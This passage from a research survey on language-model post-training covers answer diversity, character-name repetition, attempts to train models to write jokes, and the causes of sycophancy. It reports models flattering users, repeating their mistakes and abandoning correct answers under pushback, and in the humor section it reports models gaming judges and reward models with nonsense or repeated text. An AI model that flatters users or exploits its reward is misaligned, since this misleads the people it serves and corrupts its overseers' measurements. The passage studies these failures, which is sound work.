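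The training used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and no KL penalty. The largest improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. A model judge's creativity score for its five-sentence stories rose from 2.67 to 2.86, but the score for its new uses for everyday objects fell from 3.37 to 3.35. Across 100 requests for ten unrelated words, the share of distinct words in its answers rose from 26% to 28%. That share fell from 20% to 10% in the smallest model and from 16% to 11% in the middle one.

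The 8-billion-parameter model got worse at one mathematics competition, solving 20 of 30 problems instead of 24, but did as well as before on the next year's. The two smaller models improved at mathematics. Deshpande and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a different task, so the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from word association.

### Matching the variety of people

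Extra variety is useful only up to a point, and the variety in people's answers is one possible target. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split 50–30–20 among three answers, their collision probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that splits 90–5–5 has a collision probability of about 0.82, which is 2.1 times the human figure. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and below 1 means it is too varied.

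Their models were mostly too uniform on opinion surveys. In programming, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike in structure than people's, while both Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's. Mistakes may explain some of the extra variety, since the human programs had all passed their tests and the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

SFT on human answers moved ratios that were too high or too low toward the human level. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the typical ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that level, but early in its training on one survey its ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

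Skobelev and colleagues prove that this correction has to happen if training goes well enough:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here C is collision probability, p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. SFT trains the model to reduce this divergence, so with enough data the model's variety must approach the human level. But a model can match the human level of variety and still get people's opinions wrong. For example, a model that gives people's least popular answer half the time and their most popular one a fifth of the time also has a collision probability of 0.38.

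Matching human variety is a sensible goal for a survey but a modest one for comedy, because a model that perfectly imitated the jokes people post online would repeat old puns as often as people do.

### Banning a habit

A developer can also forbid the repeated answers. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tried this with character names, using 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Without any intervention, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

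Telling models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Giving each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and telling it not to use them reduced matches among those names from 7.0% to 0.2%. But matches among other names rose to 1.4%, the highest figure for any strategy in the study. Gemma 3, for example, used the name Hemlock 44 times. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. They also saw it in a version of Gemma that an earlier team had fine-tuned to avoid stock names and phrases.

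By these figures, the ban still removed more than three quarters of the repetition, so the new habits were much weaker than the old ones. The larger problem was that the names became less natural. In the English stories, the share of names found in official records of first names fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, began naming them and used "Zorvath" 78 times.

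The most effective remedy combined Verbalized Sampling with a running count of names. The model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. A program picked one set, avoiding names that had already appeared too often. Without the count, this procedure reduced matches by 89%, to 0.8%. Adding the count reduced them to 0.4%. With placeholders alone, where each model filled in the blanks afterward, Elara remained the top name in 8 of 19 models.

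The count mattered most for persistent habits. Without it, Elara stayed the most common name in all 209 stories from one Qwen model, at 9% to 12% of characters. A chat model that answers each user separately has no such count, so it can't adjust for having already given the same name to thousands of other people.

Better names did not clearly make better stories. Three readers, one of whom co-wrote the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each. Where they reached a verdict, they judged the names from the strictest version of the method more natural than the ordinary ones in 6 of 8 pairs, but the ordinary story more creative in 7 of 10. Neither result is statistically significant. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found that stories became more alike when the prompt didn't supply things to include, and that telling the model to avoid clichéd names hardly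 changed this.

### A wider spread or deliberate surprise?

To surprise on purpose, a model must also give the expected answer when the user needs it. Soft Preference Learning can't distinguish these cases, because one setting of α applies to every prompt. In mathematics, this was a disadvantage on easy and medium problems, where ordinary DPO did best because its most likely answer was usually right. Extra variety helped only on the hardest problems, and only when the model had many attempts. On the hard grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning outperformed ordinary DPO by 10%.

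The experiments with Diverse Preference Optimization covered only inventing people and stories. They show that training can make rare answers common where variety is welcome, but they did not test whether the model would still answer consistently when only one answer is correct, as with the capital of Australia. Verbalized Sampling did not reduce factual accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests. However, the user has to decide when to apply it, just as the user decides when to raise the temperature for limericks.

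Dierking and colleagues propose a training method that does address timing. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear. A model judge then identifies the prompts on which several perspectives are appropriate, and only those prompts count toward a penalty for missing the target. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the mix of perspectives moved closer to the target while training also raised the reward for a different value.

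For jokes, a developer could ask for a mix of puns, absurdity and deadpan in playful chats without changing the answers to tax questions. But the researchers prove that, at the optimum, their target changes only how often each category appears. Within a category, answers keep the proportions ordinary RLHF would give them, so the model would still favor its stock pun over other puns.

So far, these methods have mainly made answers more varied. They show that models can still give unusual answers after post-training and that training can make those answers more frequent. To surprise on purpose, a model would also need to recognize when a request leaves room for an unusual answer, and its training would need a reward that scores good unusual answers above bad ones.

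## Can a model be trained to be funny?

Researchers have tried to reward good jokes over bad ones using readers' votes, model judges and a formula based on humor theory. In most of their experiments, reinforcement learning on these rewards helped little. Having a model imitate good jokes, or write many and keep the best, has worked better.

### Cartoon captions

Early chat models mostly repeated a small set of jokes. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. Tikhonov and Ivanov report in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) that more than 90% of them were the same 25 jokes.

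Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, tested whether preference training could do better. They used *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, where readers rate each caption as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and released more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open chat model, to imitate contest captions (SFT). They then trained the SFT model further, once with RLHF and once with DPO, using pairs in which one caption had a clearly higher rating. They also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the original model writes several captions and the one the reward model scores highest is kept.

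Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. GPT-4-family models compared each set of ten with ten human entries, and separately compared the best caption from each set. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won against the ten top-rated human entries and against ten from the middle of the ranking.

| Captions by | Group, against top ten | Group, against middle ten | Best caption, against top ten | Best caption, against middle ten |
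|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 5.0 | 25.8 | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B, best-of-N | 6.6 | 35.7 | 1.7 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 3.9 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B, RLHF | 8.8 | 24.7 | 2.2 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 9.3 | 31.3 | 10.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 86.8 | 42.9 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54.4 | 88.5 | 40.1 | 79.7 |

SFT made the model worse, probably because most of the entries it imitated were not very funny. RLHF and DPO reversed the decline, and DPO helped more. The DPO model's best caption beat the best of the middling human entries in 30% of comparisons, up from 13% for the original model. But neither the RLHF model nor the DPO model beat the top entries in much more than 10% of comparisons, and a larger model with no special training did far better than both.

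The judges also overrated the models. They preferred Claude 3 Opus's captions to the top ten human entries 54% of the time, but six crowd workers preferred them only 34% of the time. A former cartoon editor of the magazine preferred them 1.6% of the time and complained that AI captions were too wordy.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. At the Edinburgh Fringe in 2026, the comedian Garrett Millerick competed every night with an AI clone trained on material from his fifteen-year career. The Royal Institution's *Comedy vs AI* (2026), which advertises the next round, calls the results "fascinating, unexpected and slightly terrifying" but gives no scores. Landymore (2026), in *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*, relays an anecdote from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who told colleagues that the Claude they presented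 as having solved humor clearly hadn't.

### Imitating six comic personas

HumorGen, the small model that learned more from imitation than from DPO, shows that better examples can help. Ajayi and Mitra trained it by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of larger ones. The larger models were Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, and the prompts were 1,200 news headlines and word pairs.

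For each prompt, the larger models wrote four jokes in each of six personas. Most of the personas were based on theories of humor. The Cynic, for example, drew on superiority theory and mocked hypocrisy, while the Neurotic drew on the release of tension and worried aloud. The Absurdist and the Observer both relied on incongruity, the first through dream logic and the second through awkward social habits. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the 24 jokes in pairs and ranked them.

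Ajayi and Mitra used the ranking in three ways:

- For SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the top ten jokes for each prompt, 12,000 in all. Keeping ten instead of one preserved a mixture of styles.
- For DPO, they continued from the SFT model with 6,000 pairs, each matching a joke from the top five with one from the bottom five.
- For an offline version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), they used all 24 jokes.

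GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Normally the model keeps writing new answers as it learns, but in the offline version it learned only from the 24 existing jokes, with more weight on the higher-ranked ones.

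On 50 headlines, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the SFT model had a rating of 1,140, the DPO model 1,135 and the GRPO model 1,090. At these ratings, the SFT model should win 50.7% of its contests with the DPO model, which is no real difference, and about 57% with the GRPO model. All three rated below GPT-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though on a broader set of 400 prompts the SFT and DPO models rated higher than Gemini.

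DPO had little room to improve the model because SFT had already trained it to imitate the top five jokes for each prompt, which were also the winners in the DPO pairs. In the caption study, SFT used mediocre examples, so DPO could still move the model toward better ones.

Ajayi and Mitra blame GRPO's lower rating on a few excellent jokes that raised the group average, which left most of the other jokes with a negative advantage (the median advantage was −0.479). Another possible reason is that the offline version still trained the model to imitate weak jokes, though with a smaller weight, while SFT left them out.

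Two further experiments made the model less funny, according to the judge. In one, the small model also learned to write out the larger models' reasoning before each joke. These versions usually ranked lower, apparently because they had learned to explain their jokes.

In the other, the SFT model trained further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli. Its rating fell from 1,084 to 653, which implies it would lose about 92% of contests with the earlier version. Ajayi and Mitra think jokes written for live delivery read badly on the page. The jokes also came from a web page of expired topical comedy, so some may have depended on old news. A model judge may also favor the style of other models.

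Llama 3.3 70B chose the training jokes and was also the main judge of the results, so the model may have learned that judge's preferences. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had no part in choosing the jokes, also rated SFT and DPO nearly equal. The evidence from human judges is weaker. Three people compared 60 pairs of good jokes, and the Llama judge matched their consensus on 35. If each verdict was a choice between two jokes, random guessing would match the consensus at least that often about 12% of the time.

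### Rewarding surprise and relevance

Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, tried to build the incongruity theory into the reward itself. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first imitated about 70,000 of the best-rated *New Yorker* captions. GRPO then trained it on the average of two scores. One came from a reward model fitted to readers' ratings, and the other from a formula:

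score = ½ · log p(x|y) − ½ · log p(y|x)

Here x is a description of the cartoon, y is the caption, and p is a probability under a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term rewards relevance, because it is higher when the model can predict the description from the caption. The second term is half the caption's surprisal, so it rewards surprise. Lange averaged both terms over the number of tokens so that longer texts would not be at a disadvantage.

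Lange also tried the reward model alone, the formula alone and each half of the formula alone. None of them made the captions funnier. The reward model's average score was 0.847 or 0.848 for every version at the lower of two temperatures, and more than 70% of the captions were word for word the same as before GRPO.

To check that the software worked, Lange rewarded captions only for reaching a minimum length, and that reward rose by 26% in 500 steps. Removing the KL penalty from the humor training changed nothing. Raising the learning rate, which lets each step change the model more, increased the humor score from 0.846 to 1.093 in one run, but the model then wrote the same text for all 44 validation cartoons. In some runs the model ended up writing "sorry", and in others a string of "myth myth myth", which the reward model scored above ordinary captions.

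Forty-six people then ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. The human caption, which came from the top tenth of contest entries, was first in 66.4% of the 920 rankings. The SFT caption was first in 18.9% and the GRPO caption in 14.7%. People ranked SFT above GRPO 51.8% of the time, which could easily be chance. But the reward model scored captions from every trained version above human ones in about 60% of comparisons. The human captions in those comparisons were a general sample rather than the top tenth, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

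On a second task, changing one word of a news headline, this kind of reward model could misjudge what readers found funny. In a headline about the future of Florida politics, one writer replaced "Florida" with "tree". Readers rated the result 0.4 out of 3, but the reward model predicted 2.94. In another headline, Donald Trump presses a red button and a butler brings a Coke. Readers rated the change from "Coke" to "comb" 2.6, but the model predicted 0.23.

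"Tree politics" is surprising but means nothing, while the comb alludes to long-running jokes about Trump's hair. Lange concludes that the reward model detected incongruity but not its resolution. The formula has a similar weakness, because a caption can be improbable and mention the right animal without giving the reader a second way to understand the scene.

The headline models learned the hair joke, but they applied it everywhere. All of them changed "attack" to "toupee" in a headline about German police averting a terrorist attack. The task required a joke every time, so it doesn't test whether the models can refrain from joking, but it does show that they came to use this joke automatically.

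The reward for surprise even reduced variety. Distinct words fell from 22.6% of replacements in the SFT model to 20.5% after training on the combined reward. A word such as "dog" is improbable in almost any headline, so a model can earn the reward repeatedly with a few words.

Lange's model either stayed where it was or collapsed. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), which describes a similar pipeline for captioning memes, includes a bound that helps explain why there is so little room between those outcomes. If the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point is at most τ, and humor is scored from 0 to 1, the average humor of the model's captions can't fall by more than √(τ/2). With τ = 0.02, it can fall by at most 0.1. The inequality behind this bound works in both directions, so humor can't rise by more than 0.1 either.

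### Writing jokes for GPT-4.1

A capable general-purpose model can also be a poor judge to train against. An informal 2025 experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on GPT-4.1's scores of its jokes. When GPT-4.1 was told to score only how funny each joke was, Qwen settled on well-known jokes. When a longer rubric also counted originality, Qwen moved to absurd scenes followed by a "bonus joke", and adding the bonus joke raised its scores. When GPT-4.1 was told to give a single humor score that took originality into account, Qwen wrote several jokes about people cheated by the devil.

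GPT-4.1's scores climbed steadily, and the best jokes got 9 out of 10. People who read them mostly found them senseless.

A model trained to be funny can exploit the errors of the judge that scores its jokes. Each score reflects both how funny the joke is and the judge's error. Suppose a decent joke deserves 6 and gets 6, while a disjointed one deserves 2 but gets 7 because the judge mistakes randomness for wit. Training then favors the disjointed joke. Over thousands of attempts, the model finds more jokes like it, because jokes that the judge greatly overrates are often easier to find than funnier ones.

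Changing the judge's instructions sometimes helped. When a reader asked Claude 3.7 about one of the jokes, it gave the joke 6 out of 10 but could not explain what was funny. After the reader asked for complete honesty and said that some of the jokes would be bad, it gave the joke 3 and correctly described it as disjointed. Another reader who tried something similar got the same criticism but a score of 7.

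### Writing many jokes and choosing one

An imperfect reward model may still be useful for choosing among captions that have already been written. In the caption study, best-of-N sampling and RLHF used the same reward model. As a group, the best-of-N captions beat the middling human entries in 35.7% of comparisons, while the RLHF captions did so in 24.7%. Zhang, Jain and colleagues suggest that the reward model could rank ordinary captions fairly well, but that RLHF led the language model to write unusual ones, which the reward model scored wrongly. Best-of-N only selects from captions the original model writes. However, it did not improve the single best caption, and its groups of captions were less varied.

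A model is more likely to produce a funny joke if it writes many. If 2% of its jokes are really funny, a batch of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98^50). If 10% are, the chance is 99.5%. The hard part is then picking out a funny one.

Tikhonov and Ivanov built a contest entry around this idea. SemEval-2026 included a contest in which systems wrote jokes about a given headline or containing given words, and people compared the results in pairs. Their system worked in four steps:

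1. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 listed and refined associations with the prompt, then combined them into 50 candidate jokes. The prompts also asked for less probable answers, as in Verbalized Sampling.
2. A program removed jokes that broke the rules and kept one from each set of near-duplicates.
3. A language model compared the remaining jokes in pairs on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor.
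4. A simple statistical model of the audience used those features to predict which joke people would prefer, and the predictions produced a ranking.

The audience model learned from 2,543 comparisons by visitors to a joke-rating website, excluding those in which both jokes were good or both were bad. The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

This is the strongest result from human judges among these experiments, but it applies to the whole system. The contest had no version that picked one of the 50 jokes at random, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the audience model added to three strong joke writers. The judges also compared the systems with one another, not with comedians.

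In *HumorSkills*, Kim and Chilton applied the same approach to one audience, members of Generation Z who like captions on Instagram photos. Their system described a photo in detail and invented social conflicts that the photo might represent, such as a bad breakup or an unfair group project. A version of GPT-3.5 then wrote 30 captions, half about the photo and half about the conflicts, and a version of GPT-4o acting as a Gen Z humor expert chose five.

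Kim and Chilton trained the caption-writing model on only 80 popular Instagram comments. They had wanted to train GPT-4o on them, but its fine-tuning service rejected the comments as "sensitive content". A safety filter can therefore keep a model from learning an audience's humor before any rater has expressed a preference.

Thirty-two people rated captions from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny) without knowing that AI had written some of them. HumorSkills captions averaged 2.27. Captions from GPT-4o with a simple prompt averaged 0.213 points lower, and the five most popular human captions for each photo averaged 0.078 points higher.

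Kim and Chilton say their system is as funny as the top human captions. The difference in scores just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), which doesn't show that the two are equal. But any gap was small, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the human advantage was 0.157 points. All the average scores were below 3, the score for "somewhat funny".

The system beat GPT-4o again on everyday photos, by 0.291 points, and on museum art, by 0.175. It differed from plain GPT-4o in several ways, so its advantage may have come from the descriptions, the invented conflicts, the trained writer or the final choice.

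### Variety, judgment and audience

Loss of variety explains ChatGPT's 25 jokes, but not most of the later failures. DPO made Mistral's captions more varied, raising its score from 0.53 to 0.71 on a measure of how much ten captions for the same cartoon differed in meaning. The top human entries scored slightly higher, at 0.75. Zhang, Jain and colleagues suspect that the increase came from the many different human captions in the training pairs. Mistral's captions still lost to the top human entries about nine times in ten.

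Some small models may lack good comic ideas. Lange examined 1,400 captions that seven versions of the Qwen model wrote for two cartoons. About 36% used no comic device, and only 24% engaged with what made the scene odd, so a better method of choosing captions would have found few good ones. This was one person's judgment of captions for only two cartoons, but Lange's other experiments also suggest that the ideas were missing, because changing the reward or the algorithm never produced them.

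Weak judgment of what is funny is the explanation with the most evidence. It accounts for "tree politics", the captions containing "sorry" and the jokes about the devil. It also explains why the same reward model could be more useful for filtering captions than for training a model to write them.

Unreliable judging may partly explain why DPO added nothing in HumorGen too. On pairs of good jokes, the judge matched the human consensus 58% of the time. If its training labels had been that unreliable, 42 of every 100 pairs would have favored the worse joke and canceled out 42 of the correct pairs. The labels were probably better than that, because the actual pairs set high-ranked jokes against low-ranked ones.

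A judge that has learned why a joke works may be harder to exploit. Vural and colleagues rewarded explanations that were true to the drawing, but they trained their model to choose captions, not write them. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether such a judge would remain reliable as the reward for a model that writes thousands of captions to get a high score.

The remaining explanation is that there is no single audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained a separate preference model on each of three sets of human choices, then tested each model on all three. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

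| Trained on | Reddit votes | Paid raters | Joke-rating website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Paid raters | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Joke-rating website | 61 | 61 | 77 |

The model trained on Reddit votes was useless for predicting what the other two groups found funny, but the model trained on paid raters predicted Reddit's votes better than it predicted the paid raters' own choices. So people share some standards, such as a preference for a clear punchline, and each community adds its own. The top-rated caption in Kim and Chilton's study compared a man with a square haircut to a Minecraft character, in slang that an older reader might not recognize.

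Divided taste can't be the whole problem, because human writers face it too. In Lange's comparison, readers preferred the human caption to the SFT caption 83% of the time on cartoons where they broadly agreed, and 60% of the time on cartoons where they didn't. Agreement by itself makes results more lopsided, which accounts for part of this gap, but it doesn't explain why readers who agreed usually chose the human caption over the model's.

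Audience matters more for a chat assistant than for a caption contest. Kim and Chilton knew whom they were writing for, and Tikhonov and Ivanov could have website visitors stand in for the contest's judges. An assistant often has to infer from only a few lines of conversation whether the user would enjoy a pun, a dark joke or a reference to Minecraft.

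## Why do trained models avoid disagreeing with people?

A candid model has to tell users when they are wrong, and chat models often don't. The usual explanation is that raters favor answers that match people's views, reward models learn this preference, and optimization amplifies it. Experiments support each step, but studies from 2026 found much of the behavior in models that had not yet had preference training.

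### The standard account

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first stated this explanation in full in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, even though they could identify the right poet when asked. When users responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

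To test whether raters encourage models to avoid disagreement, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. With the other features held constant, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthful answers.

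Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 also favored agreement in some cases and correction in others. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 misconceptions, comparing answers that endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. The model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates how much it favored agreement, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a related reward model. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

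Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the top-scoring one, the answers repeated fewer mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues thought earlier training probably contributed.

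### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a prompt contains a false claim, and a share p of the starting model's answers agree with it while the rest correct it. Perfect training changes the share that agree by:

change in agreement = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

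Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. The symbols r, β and Z mean the same as in the formula for the RLHF optimum. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

If the KL penalty is strong, this condition reduces to comparing average rewards, so agreement increases when agreeing answers score higher on average. If the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can determine whether agreement increases. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user. The correcting answers all score 0.5, while a tenth of the agreeing answers score 2 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.2. At β = 2, training reduces agreement slightly, from 50% to 48%. At β = 0.5 it raises agreement to 70%, and at β = 0.1 to nearly 100%. So a reward model that favors correction on average can still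 produce a sycophantic model if it greatly overrates a few agreeing answers.

The average rewards for agreeing and correcting answers depend on how raters choose between them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most pairs and still get the lower average reward. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of ten pairs but only 5% prefer it in the other, the average log-odds is about −0.11.

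Shapira and colleagues then checked how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and correcting answers did on the rest. Keeping the top-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

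### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

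OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The company had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effects of the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Still, the explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone with a misconception tends to like an answer that shares it, and ChatGPT users rate answers to their own messages.

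### How much raters favor agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines raters' choices separately for different kinds of claim. A model judge placed each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The lower half of the table shows the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

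| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Difference, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

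Overall, raters had a modest preference for agreement, and much of it was for agreement with valid claims. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored agreement even with invalid claims about morals and relationships. These voters write their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

Optimization would still amplify a modest preference for agreement. With ties left out, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF. If both answers start out equally likely, training on that preference at β = 0.1 would lead the model to give the more agreeable one about 97% of the time. A reward model that learned to reward agreement from examples where the user was right might also reward it when the user is wrong.

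Besides raters, a model judge's rubric and the prompt can also increase agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a model judge. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's rubric emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony than when it downplayed them. Without any training, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

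### Yielding on facts and saving face

Sycophancy benchmarks measure different behaviors. SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputes the model's answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, some of which cite sources. The main score here is how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In an opinion benchmark by Perez and colleagues, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which side of a political, philosophical or research question the model supports. A model that ignored users' beliefs would agree with them about half the time.

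The ELEPHANT benchmark covers personal advice, which often has no correct answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases the benchmark on the sociological idea of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others, and defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. The table compares the answers of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, with people's answers to the same 3,027 questions.

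| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Using hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope or reflect | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

A fifth measure uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models excused 42% of the posters whom the forum's users had blamed. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". In a related study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

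A model that excuses fewer people is not necessarily more candid. When the models could answer only that the poster was or wasn't at fault, Gemini 1.5 Flash excused 18% of the posters whom Reddit had blamed, but it also blamed 47% of those whom Reddit had cleared. GPT-4o excused 52% of the first group and blamed 5% of the second. If we subtract each model's rate of blaming cleared posters from its rate of blaming those Reddit had blamed, Gemini scores 35 points and GPT-4o scores 43. By this measure, GPT-4o was better at telling the two groups apart, and Gemini excused fewer posters partly because it blamed people more readily overall.

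Comfort and indirect language concern how the model says something, and are roughly the opposite of bluntness. The other three behaviors concern what it tells the user, so they bear on candor. For the ELEPHANT study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues also examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. They found that the preferred answers contained more comfort and more indirect language, but found no difference in how often answers accepted the user's assumptions or suggested only coping. So for personal advice, there is clearer evidence that preference data discourages bluntness than that it discourages candor.

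### Where sycophancy appears in training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran versions of all three benchmarks on successive checkpoints of three open models. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
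| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Olmo 3's largest increase on opinions came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

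The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because a neutral model would score about 50% on opinions. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that after SFT and 42.0 points above it after DPO, so 83% of the excess was there before DPO. The ELEPHANT scores mostly reflect manner, since three of their four parts measure comfort or indirect language. Those three parts rose sharply at SFT, while the base models already accepted most of the users' assumptions.

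Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They extracted a steering vector from each model and measured how closely training examples matched it. Adding this vector to the model's internal activations makes the model more sycophantic. SFT and preference data had broadly similar average matches, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. This comparison may understate the effect of preference training, in which a model learns from the difference between two answers. In all three model families, the preferred answers matched the sycophancy vector more closely than the rejected ones.

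Preference training may also have influenced the SFT stage indirectly, because larger preference-trained models wrote many of the SFT examples.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

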